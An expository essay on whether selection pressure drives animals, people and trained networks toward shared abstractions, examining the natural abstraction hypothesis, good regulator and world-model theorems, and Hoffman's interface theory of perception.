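# Does selection drive different minds towards the same abstractions?

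## The argument from selection and its premises

A mouse fleeing a cat has to track where the cat is and which way it is moving, but not how each of the cat's hairs moves, which its brain could not track anyway. The world contains far more detail than any animal, person or machine can store, so every mind works with simplified models that leave most of it out. The argument from selection is meant to show that minds under similar pressure will end up with similar models, which leave out roughly the same things. In outline, its premises are that selection favours minds that act effectively, that acting effectively with limited resources requires good simplified models, and that the environment determines which simplified models are good.

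The underlying question is epistemological. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether there are natural kinds, meaning categories that reflect real structure in the world and not just human conventions. The argument from selection addresses this dispute through the processes that shape minds.

*Natural Abstractions* (Lang et al., 2023) uses the example of a mouse and a cat to explain why creatures with different goals might attend to the same features of their surroundings. Distant parts of the environment mostly do not influence one another in ways that anyone could feasibly predict. A moving hair disturbs the air slightly, but noise washes out the disturbance long before it could affect the mouse. The cat's position and direction have steadier effects. They matter to the mouse, and they would matter just as much to a dog that wanted to chase the cat or a person carrying a tray across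 the kitchen.

### Abstraction, selection and convergence

An abstraction is a summary of a system that discards most of its detail and keeps the information needed for some range of predictions. The standard example is a gear. John Wentworth, in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), describes a gear as a huge number of atoms rattling around, so a full description would need several numbers for every atom. Predicting what the gearbox will do requires only one number, the gear's angle of rotation.

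In *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), Callum McDougall expresses the idea as a function. Let X be the complete state of a system and Y something elsewhere that X influences. Noise wipes out most of the detail in X before it reaches Y. An abstraction is a function f(X) that captures whatever gets through (statisticians would call it a summary statistic). For the gear, X is the position and velocity of every atom, and f(X) is the angle. The function depends only on X because a good abstraction should help predict many outside objects. An astronomer can treat a star as a point mass to predict a planet's trajectory, and can do the same for other bodies far from the star. But the astronomer can't use the point mass to predict whether the star will go supernova, because that depends on things it leaves out, such as chemical composition.

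A cognitive system is anything that takes in information, models its surroundings and acts or predicts on that basis. Animals, people and trained neural networks are all examples. Selection pressure is any process that keeps or copies systems that perform better. Natural selection is the obvious case. Training a neural network also counts, although it repeatedly adjusts one system to reduce its errors, whereas evolution selects among the members of a population.

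Convergence means that different systems arrive at the same abstractions, or at ones that translate into each other, without copying them from one another. For example, two workshops converge if they work out gear ratios independently, but not if one learns them from the other. The definition allows for translation because one system may store an angle in degrees and another in radians. *Natural Abstraction: Convergent Preferences Over Information Structures* (2023) proposes that two systems have the same abstraction only if their decisions depend on the same coarse-grained information about the environment. Two mechanics who base their decisions about a gear only on its angle meet this condition, whatever notation they use.

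### The exchange of 2021

McDougall's post, published on the forum LessWrong on 14 December 2021, surveyed the evidence on Wentworth's hypothesis that a wide variety of cognitive systems will learn the same abstractions. Wentworth replied in the comments that the survey consisted mostly of arguments against the hypothesis and answers to them. He had seen few positive reasons to expect it to be true, and he asked what McDougall thought they were.

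McDougall granted the point. He wrote that he had started from the fact that the abstractions he used seemed natural to him, and had then gone through the objections to check whether he was merely anthropomorphising. He also gave some reasons that did not depend on how natural the abstractions seemed to him. Neural networks had shown some signs of human-like concepts, and people from different cultures seemed to share enough concepts to be able to disagree. But the reason he put first was competitive pressure. Evolution had partly selected humans for their ability to act in the world and improve their situations. Abstractions are high-level models of the things one might care about and of how those things interact with everything else, so there should have been pressure on humans to find good ones.

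He then extended the argument beyond humans. He said that "the abstractions should be a function of the environment", and that other systems under competition, for instance under pressure to compute efficiently, should converge on the same ones. The argument did not seem to him to depend on the specifics of human cognition or on which hypotheses humans find simple.

The argument depends mostly on this extension, which fits poorly with McDougall's original post. In the post, McDougall warned that an AI would develop abstractions like ours only if it had similar priors, a prior being the weight a learner gives to hypotheses before it sees the evidence. Wentworth objected that data should outweigh the prior in all but extreme cases. McDougall did not repeat this condition in his reply, and he did not need it if the environment really does determine which abstractions are good.

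### Four premises and a conclusion

McDougall made the whole argument in a few sentences of a comment and hedged it throughout with "seems" and "should". It can be written out in the following steps.

1. Selection rewards effective action.
2. Effective action under limited resources requires accurate high-level models.
3. Which high-level models are good depends on the environment and not on the mind that uses them.
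4. Other competing systems face the same demands.
5. Therefore those systems converge on the same abstractions.

The opening premise would be false of any system that selection kept for a reason other than effective action. A peacock's tail does not help it move around, and chance alone can spread a trait through a small population. McDougall's "partly" allows for such cases. Artificial networks raise a different difficulty, because training rewards a score, which a network can earn without acting on anything. An image classifier, for example, earns its score by labelling pictures correctly. Replacing "effective action" with good performance on whatever the selection process measures repairs the premise, and makes it nearly true by definition. The set of goals or problems that the process measures can be called the system's task range. This change limits a later step of the argument, because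 two systems then face the same demands only to the extent that their task ranges agree.

The premise about accurate models contains two claims, that a system needs a model to act well and that the model must be accurate. Either could be false on its own. A mouse that bolts whenever a shadow grows quickly may have no internal representation of a cat, yet live as long as a mouse that has one. Even if a model is necessary, an inaccurate one may work as well or better. A needless sprint does a mouse little harm, but failing to notice a cat can kill it, so a mouse that often sees cats that aren't there could outlive one that detects them accurately. The premise holds only if such shortcuts stop working once the tasks become varied enough.

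The argument relies most on premise 3, about the environment, to extend its conclusion from one mind to another. The premise would be false if two systems in the same surroundings, with the same resources, did best with different models because they differed in their goals, senses or priors. The astronomer's star looks like a counterexample, because a point mass is a good model of it for someone plotting orbits and a bad one for someone waiting for it to explode. Lang and his co-authors accept that the usefulness of an abstraction depends on what its user needs to predict. They reply that most systems need to predict similar things because so little information travels far enough to be predictable, as the mouse example illustrates.

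Martín Soto, in *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent* (2024), doubts that even an abstraction like pressure is bound to be useful regardless of which large-scale features an observer is trying to track. Alfred Harwood raises many of the same issues in *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024). A participant in the discussion with Soto replied that maps do depend on the map-maker, but it doesn't follow that the territory permits any map, as people sometimes assume. The reply seems right, but it only defends the claim that the environment rules out most abstractions, while the premise is the much larger claim that the environment picks out the good ones with no contribution from the mind.

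Premise 4 would fail if the other systems were under different demands, and some of them are. A creature that hunts by smell gets different information from the same field than one that hunts by sight. Systems also differ in their resources. In the same comment to McDougall, Wentworth expected AI systems to use the kinds of concepts a human could also use, but he made an exception for very large hardware, which might use brute force to handle abstractions that do not fit into a human brain. If limited resources drive minds to abstract, a system with far looser limits is under less pressure to abstract as we do, so the argument gives less reason to expect it to think like us.

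Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. If several quite different models are equally good in an environment, systems under identical pressure could end up with different ones. A selection process may also never find a good model that exists, because evolution and training both proceed by small changes to what is already there. Wentworth now allows for this second problem. Lang and his co-authors report his working guess that the systems which share abstractions are "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures", which makes the way selection works part of the claim. The first problem remains, and it affects how much convergence one can expect.

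### What the argument supports in the natural abstraction hypothesis

The hypothesis that McDougall was discussing is broader than the argument he gave for it. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the world supports low-dimensional summaries that a wide variety of cognitive systems will learn and use. Wentworth divides it into three parts:

- **Abstractability.** For most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system can hold all the information that is relevant far away from it.
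- **Human compatibility.** These summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
- **Convergence.** A wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries.

Wentworth regards abstractability and human compatibility as empirical claims. To test them, he proposed simulating something realistic in low-level detail, working out which information survives at a distance, and checking whether there is little of it and whether it matches concepts that people recognise. He treats convergence as more mathematical. Ideally, he would have theorems about which systems learn which abstractions in which environments, but in 2021 he was not sure what those theorems should be. In the meantime, he suggested training a system in a simulated environment whose abstractions are already known, then looking for them inside the trained system.

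The argument from selection assumes abstractability and gives no support for it. Abstractability would be true or false of a world even if it contained no minds. Wentworth's example is a sled on a slope. Billions of things could conceivably affect its speed, including the phase of the moon, yet an experimenter who controls about a dozen variables gets the same speed every time. Selection among observers did not make the sled behave this way. If every hair on the cat affected the mouse's prospects, there would be no good small summary for selection to favour.

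Human compatibility looks closer, since McDougall's argument begins with humans. But the argument implies only that human abstractions should be good ones for the kinds of action that benefited our ancestors. Wentworth claims that human abstractions coincide with the information that is relevant far away. His claim follows only if we add the premise that the information that benefited our ancestors was of exactly that sort. The case of the mouse makes this premise plausible, but the argument from selection does not contain it.

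The argument does support convergence if its premises hold. But this falls short of Wentworth's claim that systems converge on particular summaries, because selection favours whatever the shared pressure rewards, which may not be those summaries. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) therefore separates the weaker claim that systems converge when they share pressures and environments from the claim that the abstractions lie in the world.

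### How much convergence

The claim that different minds reach the same abstractions has a stronger and a weaker form, which McDougall, following John Maxwell, treats as separate hypotheses. The unique abstraction hypothesis is that there is one definitive natural abstraction on which humans and AI systems will converge. The useful abstraction hypothesis is that people use a finite space of natural abstractions for prediction and inference, and that this space is small enough for an AI that searches widely to have a good chance of finding ones that correspond to ours. If two cultures divide the world into different categories, that counts much more against the first hypothesis than the second. McDougall suggests that navigators through history may have picked from a discrete set of abstractions. The environment would explain which abstractions were available, and the navigators' tools, aims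 and beliefs would explain which ones they picked.

Lang and his co-authors make a finer distinction, which the gear again illustrates. One system might track the gear's angular position and velocity, another its mass or temperature, and none will track the thermal motion of one particular atom. So most systems may learn subsets of the same small stock of information. This alone would not give them recognisable concepts in common. A system could track a blended quantity aω + bT, where ω is the gear's rotational velocity and T its temperature, and varying a and b gives an endless family of blends that each keep slightly different information. A further claim is therefore that the abstractions systems actually use are roughly discrete, and that they include ω and T but not the blends. Lang and his co-authors expect some fuzziness around each abstraction, but too little for neighbouring abstractions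 to merge.

Selection for good prediction does not seem enough to ensure discreteness. A system that stores ω + T and ω − T, in suitable units, has the same information about the gear as one that stores ω and T separately, and predicts equally well. By the definition given earlier, the two have converged, since either pair translates into the other. But a system with room for only one number might do best by storing a blend of speed and temperature, if its tasks depended on both together, and nobody could recover the speed from that blend.

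Two systems could both draw on the common stock of natural abstractions and still share hardly any of them. Lang and his co-authors rule this out with a separate claim, that general-purpose systems can in principle learn all the natural abstractions, even those they do not yet use. For example, a person who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but will pick it up from very few examples once some falls. The claim is about what systems can learn, so it is compatible with large differences in what they have learned.

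The possible conclusions thus range from a single set of abstractions that every selected system learns, to a small common set from which each system learns a part, to sets that merely overlap. Another commenter on McDougall's post thought that Maxwell's two hypotheses could be reconciled. The complete summary of a system, containing everything that noise does not wipe out, would be unique apart from differences of notation, and each predictor would learn some portion of it, depending on its sensors and on what it can safely ignore. If that is right, the environment determines the complete summary, but selection acts on the portions that predictors learn. The argument yields a single shared set only if premise 4 means that competing systems face exactly the same demands. If their demands are only partly alike, the argument supports at most a common set from which systems learn different parts,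 and those parts may differ greatly. For example, a mechanic who tracks a gear's speed and a fire inspector who tracks its temperature are both using natural abstractions of the same gear, but they share none until one of them has a reason to learn the other's.

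## Whether acting effectively requires a model of the world

Premise 2 would fail if most effective behaviour were like that of the mouse that bolts from growing shadows, and the question of accuracy would not arise. Several theorems, often called selection theorems, seem to rule that out for a large class of systems. They assume that a system performs well in some range of situations and derive something about the system from that. How it came to perform well makes no difference, so the theorems apply equally to evolved animals, trained networks and designed machines. In the argument from selection, premise 1 establishes that the system performs well, and the theorem would show that it therefore has a model.

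### The good regulator theorem

The best-known early result comes from cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. Conant and Ashby (1970) noted in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* that engineers regarded model-making as just one way to design a control system, and set out to show that it was necessary. They also concluded that the brain must learn by forming models of its environment to regulate survival successfully and efficiently. According to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, the paper has been cited over 1,700 times, although people still dispute whether it shows what its title claims.

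In their set-up, a system is in some state s, a regulator makes a response r, and the two together fix an outcome z. One of their examples is a hunter firing at a pheasant. The state covers the bird's flight and the gun, the response is whatever happens in the hunter's brain, and the outcome is whether the shot hits the bird. A table of probabilities p(r|s) describes how the regulator responds to each state. The regulator counts as successful if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible:

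H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and it is zero if the outcome is always the same.

To prove this, suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes answers the same state with r₁, which leads to outcome z₁, and sometimes with r₂, which leads to z₂. Suppose also that these are the only outcomes and that their overall probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The regulator could move the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3 by using r₁ more often in that state. This would lower the entropy from 0.97 to 0.88 bits, so the regulator was not optimal. In an optimal regulator, then, every response to a given state must lead to the same outcome, and the regulator can keep one response and drop the others without changing the outcomes. It is then a function h from states to responses. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system because its actions are the system's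 states "seen through a mapping h". They concede that other regulators may do just as well, but regard them as unnecessarily complex.

Critics mostly object to the word "model". *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) points out that a regulator which simply copies the state to its output would qualify. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) adds that h could be constant, so that the regulator does the same thing in every state. By this definition, a brick that holds a door open is a model of the wind, because it responds identically to every gust and keeps the outcome perfectly predictable. The definition of success is also strange, since a hunter who always misses produces as little entropy as one who always hits. *Thoughts on the good regulator theorem* calls the main theorem "correct but trivial and not very interesting".

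Another problem is that the table p(r|s) gives the regulator direct access to the state, so it never has to work out what the state is, which is the job one would expect a model to do. Wentworth fixes this by giving the regulator an observation x that may leave the state uncertain. He also has it maximise expected utility instead of minimising entropy. The best response then depends on x only through the posterior P(S|x), the probabilities of the possible states given x. So any optimal regulator without needless variation behaves exactly like one that first estimates the state and then acts on its estimate. This doesn't show that the regulator makes an estimate, because a mouse with a rule about shadows could make all the same choices as a mouse that calculates the probability of a cat.

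### When the goal arrives late

Wentworth's main result, which others have called the "gooder regulator" theorem, applies to what a system stores and not only to how it behaves. It divides the decision into two stages. The system observes x, stores something m, and loses access to x. Later it receives a second piece of information y, which settles what problem it has to solve, and it must choose its response from m and y alone. The theorem has four conditions:

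- The system makes the best possible decisions, judged by expected utility.
- Information arrives before the system needs it, so the system has to keep it.
- Storage is costly, and the system keeps as little as it can without making its decisions worse.
- The later problems are varied enough that for any two different posteriors, at least one problem has different best responses.

Suppose a woman looks at the morning sky, which can indicate a 10, 40 or 80 per cent chance of rain. If she will only have to decide whether to carry an umbrella, which is worth the trouble above 50 per cent, she can forget everything except whether the chance was 80 per cent. To decide whether to hang out the washing, which is worthwhile only below 25 per cent, she has to tell 10 per cent from 40. If she doesn't know which decision she will face, she has to remember which of the three chances the sky indicated,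 but not which of two differently shaped clouds she saw if both indicate 40 per cent.

The general proof follows the same steps. If two observations give the same posterior, the same strategy is optimal for both, because the decision problem is the same for every y. If they give different posteriors, their optimal strategies differ, because the best responses differ for at least one y. When y arrives, the system's only information about x is m, so m must differ whenever the posteriors do. Since storage is minimal, m must also be the same whenever the posteriors are the same. Therefore m corresponds one-to-one with the posterior P(S|x). Wentworth assumes for simplicity that there is only one optimal strategy, but he argues that requiring minimal storage would give the same conclusion without this assumption.

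This theorem gives a much better reason to talk about a model. A brick stores no information, so it could satisfy the theorem only in a world with no information worth storing. The theorem also explains why systems with many possible goals might keep information that serves no immediate purpose. This matters for the objection, discussed later, that good abstractions depend on one's goals.

But a one-to-one correspondence doesn't determine what form the model takes. The woman could write "washing yes, umbrella no" on her hand in the morning and then forget about the weather. Her three possible notes would match the three posteriors one to one, although none of them mentions rain. The posterior also depends on the prior, so two systems that satisfy the theorem could store different things after seeing the same sky. The theorem applies only to systems that always make the best possible decision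 with the smallest possible memory. No animal does this, and the theorem gives no estimate of how much of the model an animal that comes close would have.

### Agents that cope with change

Two theorems by researchers at Google DeepMind assume a degree of competence rather than perfect performance. Both concern what an outsider could work out about an environment by watching what an agent chooses to do there. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies agents that keep making good decisions when the environment changes. The paper describes the environment as a set of variables connected by cause and effect. A change might fix the value of a variable, shift it or add noise to it, and the agent may also face a random mixture of such changes. The agent knows which change has taken place but can't practise under the new conditions. Its regret, δ, is the amount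 by which its expected utility falls short of the best possible.

One of their examples is a doctor who sorts patients by risk and moves to a ward where everyone has received an unfamiliar treatment. The treatment cures some diseases and causes side effects. To keep sorting patients well without trial and error, the doctor needs to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms.

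The theorem makes three main assumptions. The decision must not affect the parts of the environment that the payoff depends on, which is true of a diagnosis but not of steering a car. At least one possible change to the environment must alter the best decision, since otherwise the same decision would always be best. And the agent must cope with every permitted change in all the variables. If the agent is optimal under these conditions, an outsider who knows the utility function can recover the causal structure and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the payoff. The only exceptions are finely tuned environments in which some variable's effects on expected utility cancel out exactly.

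The recovery method finds the points where the agent's decision changes. Suppose that labelling a patient high-risk is 3 units better than labelling her low-risk after change A, and 1 unit worse after change B. If A occurs with probability q and B occurs otherwise, the expected advantage of the high-risk label is 3q − (1 − q). This is zero when q is a quarter, so an optimal agent switches labels there. An outsider who sees where the switch happens can calculate the ratio of the gain to the loss, and enough such ratios determine the causal model.

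If the agent is not optimal, the recovered probabilities contain errors that grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, and weak causal links may be impossible to detect. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret. They expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to reveal less of the causal structure. For example, the doctor who never leaves the first ward may need to know only which symptoms go with which risks.

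### Agents that pursue many goals

In the 2025 theorem, the environment stays fixed and the goals vary. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can always see which one it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. Each action a in a state s leads to a next state s′ with a fixed probability P(s′|s,a). Richens and colleagues define a world model as an approximation of these probabilities. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so δ is now a failure rate relative to an ideal agent.

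An agent's choices can reveal a probability, as in the example of a robot and a sticky door that opens on 70 per cent of pushes. The robot's goal is to push the door ten times and have it open either at most r times or more than r times, and it must commit to one alternative with its first action. If r is 6, "more than 6" is the better bet, with a probability of 0.65. If r is 7, "at most 7" is better, with a probability of 0.62. A perfectly competent robot therefore switches to "at most r" when r reaches 7, from which an outsider can infer that the door opens about seven times in ten. Goals with more pushes allow a finer estimate.

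For an agent that sometimes chooses badly, the switching point is less sharp, and the error in the recovered probability P is at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

For an event with a probability of one half and an agent that succeeds half as often as an ideal one, the bound on the error is 1/√(n − 1), where n is the depth of the goals. This is 0.1 at depth 101 and 0.01 at depth 10,001. If the agent succeeds only a tenth as often as the ideal, it must handle goals of depth 501 before the bound falls to 0.1. So even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if its goals are deep enough. For nearly perfect agents, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

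The bound is much less informative for rare events. If something happens once in a thousand attempts, the agent with a failure rate of one half and goals of depth 101 may be wrong by about 0.006, which is six times the event's probability. The theorem therefore allows a competent agent to ignore such an event altogether.

An agent that pursues only immediate results, by contrast, needs to know which action is most likely to produce the desired state at the next step, but not the probabilities themselves. Richens and colleagues prove that one can't infer useful bounds on any of these probabilities from the agent's choices, even if it always chooses perfectly. They conclude that a world model is necessary only for goals that take several steps.

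They also tested the recovery method on agents trained in random artificial environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's competence condition. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and the error fell with goal depth at about the rate the theorem predicts. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on competence at every goal, although a 20-state world is very small.

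Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions. The original theorem covered only agents that never act at random. An agent that can act at random could toss a coin at every either-or goal. This would guarantee it at least half of the best possible success rate, but its choices would reveal nothing about the world, so Cifuentes requires a failure rate below one half. He also extends the theorem to agents that can't see the full state of the world. It then holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the real states, and the agent can achieve one without noticing. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it could do perfectly well without knowing the underlying world. Natural selection seems to depend on the real states, since a mouse's survival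 depends on whether it has escaped the cat, whatever the mouse perceives. A system selected only on its observations may not need to know the world that produces them.

The goals in these proofs are peculiar. One example is having a branch break at most three times in ten, and it is hard to think of an animal whose survival depended on that. Richens and colleagues reply that their proof uses only a small set of goals and that many other sets would probably work. Cifuentes's proof needs only goals that offer two alternative sequences. But he warns that the version for limited observation might fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly, because his proof lets the agent wander at random indefinitely, which animals can rarely do.

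Richens and colleagues also infer that an agent must know strictly more about cause and effect to adapt to new environments than to pursue new goals in the old one. Suppose a barometer needle falls just as the weather turns. An agent can use this correlation for any goal without knowing which causes the other, and will go wrong only if somebody moves the needle by hand.

### Thermostats, reflexes and fixed rules

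The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the opposing view in 1991, arguing that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can arise from constant interaction with it, without internal representation. Many simple cases support him. Valentino Braitenberg described toy vehicles whose sensors drive their wheels directly, so that they steer towards a light or away from it. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, Wentworth observed that biologists speak of the bacterium E. coli as keeping an internal model of the world and making decisions, while their mathematical models of it are simple dynamical systems.

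In Conant and Ashby's example, when a cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. This reflex requires no forecast, because it responds to an error that has already occurred. They regard it as a reserve mechanism. Normally, cold air on the skin triggers the extra heat before the blood cools, so much so that the cow's temperature rises when an icy draught first hits it. The cow thus anticipates a heat loss, but a fixed connection from skin to muscle would be enough for this, as long as cold skin reliably comes before cold blood.

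Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, try to reconcile such cases with the claim that every good regulator has a model. They prove that whenever an agent keeps itself or its environment within acceptable limits, an observer can interpret its internal states as beliefs about the environment that change consistently with its sensory input. The theorem covers a thermostat that keeps a room between 19 and 25°C. But the observer supplies the interpretation, another observer might attribute different beliefs to the same thermostat, and the model may be trivial. The claim therefore holds only in a much weaker sense, and a thermostat's having such a model gives no reason to expect it to share any abstractions with a mouse.

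These cases all involve a narrow range of tasks. An ordinary thermostat has one goal and only needs to distinguish a room that is too cold from one that is warm enough. Suppose instead that it had to reach 21°C by seven in the morning, using as little fuel as possible, in any house where it might be installed. The right time to switch on the heating would depend on how fast the house warms up and loses heat. The thermostat couldn't determine either rate from the current temperature, so it would have to hold some information about the house.

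A fixed rule can cope with a long and complicated task if the environment is stable. A tree that sheds its leaves when the days shorten is prepared for frosts that are weeks away. It needs no model of winter because short days have always come before frost. The rule fails if the tree is moved to a place where short days don't come before frost. In Richens and Everitt's terms, the tree is competent in one environment but not robust to changes in the link between daylight and temperature.

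Brooks could answer that an agent need not store facts about the world if it can look again. This answer works against the gooder regulator theorem, which assumes that information arrives early and then disappears. But it doesn't work against the theorem about many goals, where the agent sees the complete state of its environment at every step and still has to choose between courses of action whose results it can't see yet. An agent with a single goal can make that choice with a fixed rule, but the rules for a wide range of goals must vary with the probabilities of those results, so the set of rules contains information about the probabilities.

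The need for a model is therefore a matter of degree. A bacterium in a uniform broth needs very little of one, while an animal that must find food, shelter and mates in changing conditions needs much more. Richens and colleagues suggest that the risk of death could have pushed animals past the threshold where a model is necessary, since an animal that must solve a new task at the first attempt can't rely on trial and error. Their theorem doesn't prove this conjecture about evolution, but the conjecture identifies the kind of pressure that would make premise 2 true.

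### Information without abstraction

The theorems show that a sufficiently versatile agent contains information about its world, which is weaker than the claim McDougall's argument requires, that the agent has high-level models. Richens and colleagues say that the model is encoded in the agent's policy, the rule that chooses actions based on goals and past events, and that they have not shown that the agent uses the model to plan. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* similarly notes that the 1970 theorem and its simpler corrected versions reveal nothing about internal structure on their own.

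An enormous table could list the right action for every goal and every possible history. An outsider could extract the sticky door's probability from it by the method described above, although the table has no entry for doors or probabilities. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" is still ambiguous and that one can view even a policy as implicitly containing such a model. In that broad sense the table has a world model, but it has no abstractions because it summarises nothing. Limited memory would rule out a table of that size, but that is a separate argument, because the theorem about many goals places no limit on memory.

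The theorems also start from a description of the world that the theorist has chosen. Suppose a theorist describes a gearbox by the angles of its gears. An agent that can bring the gears to any sequence of angles must then encode how the angles change. If the theorist instead describes the gearbox by the positions of all its atoms, and the other assumptions still hold, a competent agent must encode how the atoms move. No mechanic is competent in this second sense, because nobody can steer a gear's atoms into a chosen arrangement. But the theorem doesn't explain why mechanics should think in angles, because it takes the states and goals as given.

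## Whether selection favours accurate models or merely useful ones

The theorems about competent agents show that a versatile agent has information about its world, but premise 2 also requires its model to be accurate. One line of research on perception holds that natural selection favours perceptions only for being useful, and that the most useful perceptions seldom show the world as it is. That would threaten convergence too. If a lion and a rabbit both saw a meadow accurately, their perceptions would have a good deal in common, but the meadow is useful to them in very different ways, so perceptions selected only for usefulness could have much less in common.

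### The interface theory of perception

Donald Hoffman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, compares perception to a computer desktop. A file's icon may be blue and sit in a corner of the screen, but the file itself is neither blue nor in a corner. The icon is useful because it hides the machinery the user would otherwise have to deal with. According to Hoffman's interface theory, the coloured, solid objects we perceive are also icons, which guide our actions and need not resemble anything in the world.

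Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010), in *Natural selection and veridical perceptions*, state the theory more exactly. They treat a perceptual strategy as a map from states of the world to percepts and ask what the map preserves. A percept is veridical if it preserves real distinctions or structure, for example if pools that look deeper always are deeper. Naive realists believe perception preserves everything. Critical realists, who include most perception researchers according to Mark and colleagues, believe it preserves part of the world's structure. An interface strategy need not preserve any of that structure.

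A small example shows how such a strategy can win. Suppose a frog feeds at pools whose water is equally likely to be at any of four levels. Levels 2 and 3 are worth 10 to the frog. Levels 1 and 4 are worth nothing, because level 1 is too dry and level 4 too deep. The frog sees two pools, whose levels are independent, and chooses one. Its percept of each pool has only one bit, so a pool can look one of two ways.

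If the percept separates low pools (1 and 2) from high ones (3 and 4), it doesn't help the frog. Half of the pools in each group are worth 10, so the frog earns 5 on average whatever it does. If the percept instead separates good pools (2 and 3) from bad ones (1 and 4), the frog fails only when both pools are bad. This happens a quarter of the time, so the frog earns 7.5 on average.

The low/high percept preserves the order of the levels, since every high pool holds more water than every low one. The good/bad percept groups the driest pools with the deepest, but earns 50% more. A frog that could see all four levels would also earn 7.5, because it too would fail only when both pools were bad. If perceiving the extra bit of information takes any energy, the frog with the good/bad percept does better.

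Payoffs that peak in the middle are probably common, because animals have to keep their internal conditions within limits. Too little or too much water, salt or oxygen kills an animal.

### Simulated contests

Mark and colleagues simulated contests between strategies like these. Pairs of creatures took turns choosing among three territories, each holding between 1 and 100 units of a resource. The payoff followed a bell curve that peaked at 50 units. A strategy's share of the next generation depended on its payoff after a deduction for the information it used.

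Three strategies competed. Agents using the "truth" strategy saw the exact quantity and knew what each of the 100 quantities was worth. A critical realist strategy had three percepts, which divided the scale into three consecutive ranges. An interface strategy also had three percepts, but two of them each covered two separate ranges, one on either side of the peak, like the frog's "bad".

When no points were deducted for information, the truth strategy scored highest, earning between 63 and 66 points depending on its opponent, against 61 to 63 for the interface strategy and 58 to 60 for the critical realist strategy. But once the deduction exceeded about 4.3 per cent of the truth strategy's average payoff, the interface strategy took over the population. This threshold fell to 2.8 per cent with 30 territories to choose from, and to 0.5 per cent with 30 resources in each territory, because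 the truth strategy lost points for every resource it saw. The critical realist strategy died out whenever the interface strategy was present.

The truth strategy's defeat is less damaging to premise 2 than it sounds. The strategy loses because it incurs a penalty for gathering detail it doesn't need. In another simulation, dividing the scale more finely stopped raising the payoff after about ten boundaries, even when there was no penalty for information. This is what we would expect if minds need abstractions. The critical realist's defeat matters more, because it had as many percepts as its rival and incurred the same penalty for them, but used them to preserve an order that had no bearing on its payoff.

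The simulations simplify a good deal, however. Each resource had one fixed payoff curve, the environment's statistics never changed, and the creatures could not alter their percepts during their lives. Mark and colleagues acknowledge this, and conclude only that natural selection can drive accurate perception to extinction, not that it always does.

### The Fitness-Beats-Truth theorem

Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, prove a theorem that seems to generalise these results, although it compares something different. The creatures in the simulations had different percepts. In the theorem they have the same percepts and differ only in how they choose. They all know how probable each state of the world is, how states give rise to percepts, and what each state is worth to them. They can then use one of two strategies:

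- **Truth.** For each percept on offer, the creature works out the single most probable state of the world. It chooses the percept whose most probable state is worth most.
- **Fitness-only.** For each percept, the creature averages the worth of all the states that might have produced it, weighted by their probabilities. It chooses the percept with the highest average.

In an example from the paper, three foods are worth 20, 4 and 3, and each can produce either of two sensations. After the first sensation, the probabilities of the three foods are 1/13, 9/13 and 3/13. After the second, they are 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5. The truth strategy takes the first sensation to mean the food worth 4 and the second to mean the food worth 3, so it chooses the first, which is worth 5 on average. The fitness-only strategy chooses the second, which is worth 0.2 × 20 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.6 × 3 = 6.6 on average because it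 is more likely to be the food worth 20.

The theorem concerns how often this happens. If there are n percepts, and one considers all possible payoffs and prior probabilities, the chance that fitness-only strictly dominates truth is at least

(n − 3)/(n − 1).

This is 1/3 for 4 percepts and 0.8 for 11, and it approaches 1 as the number of percepts grows. In a very large population, a strategy that strictly dominates another eventually drives it to extinction.

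The proof is short. The fitness-only strategy prefers the percept with the highest average payoff by definition, so the truth strategy's favourite can't be worth more. It is worth less unless the two strategies have the same favourite. Prakash and colleagues count n ways of sharing a favourite against n(n − 1)/2 pairs of percepts, which gives a chance of 2/(n − 1), and the bound is the chance that remains. (Counting all n² combinations of favourites would make the chance of agreement smaller still, 1/n.)

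Both counts treat the two strategies' favourites as unrelated. Prakash and colleagues justify this by allowing payoffs to be almost arbitrary, so that one state's payoff cannot be used to predict those of similar states. But in nature, a pool that is a millimetre deeper usually has about the same payoff. If each percept covers a narrow range of similar states with similar payoffs, the payoff of the most probable state will be close to the average for that range, and the two strategies will nearly always agree.

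A more basic problem is what the theorem counts as truth. Suppose one in twenty rustles of a certain kind comes from a cat. A mouse using the truth strategy hears such a rustle, settles on the most probable state, which is that there is no cat, and stays where it is. A mouse using the fitness-only strategy runs, because a needless sprint does far less harm than being caught. The second mouse is better informed, because it acts on the accurate 5 per cent probability of a cat, which the first mouse treats as zero. So a mouse that often flees when there is no cat may not be misperceiving anything, because caution and false belief can produce the same behaviour.

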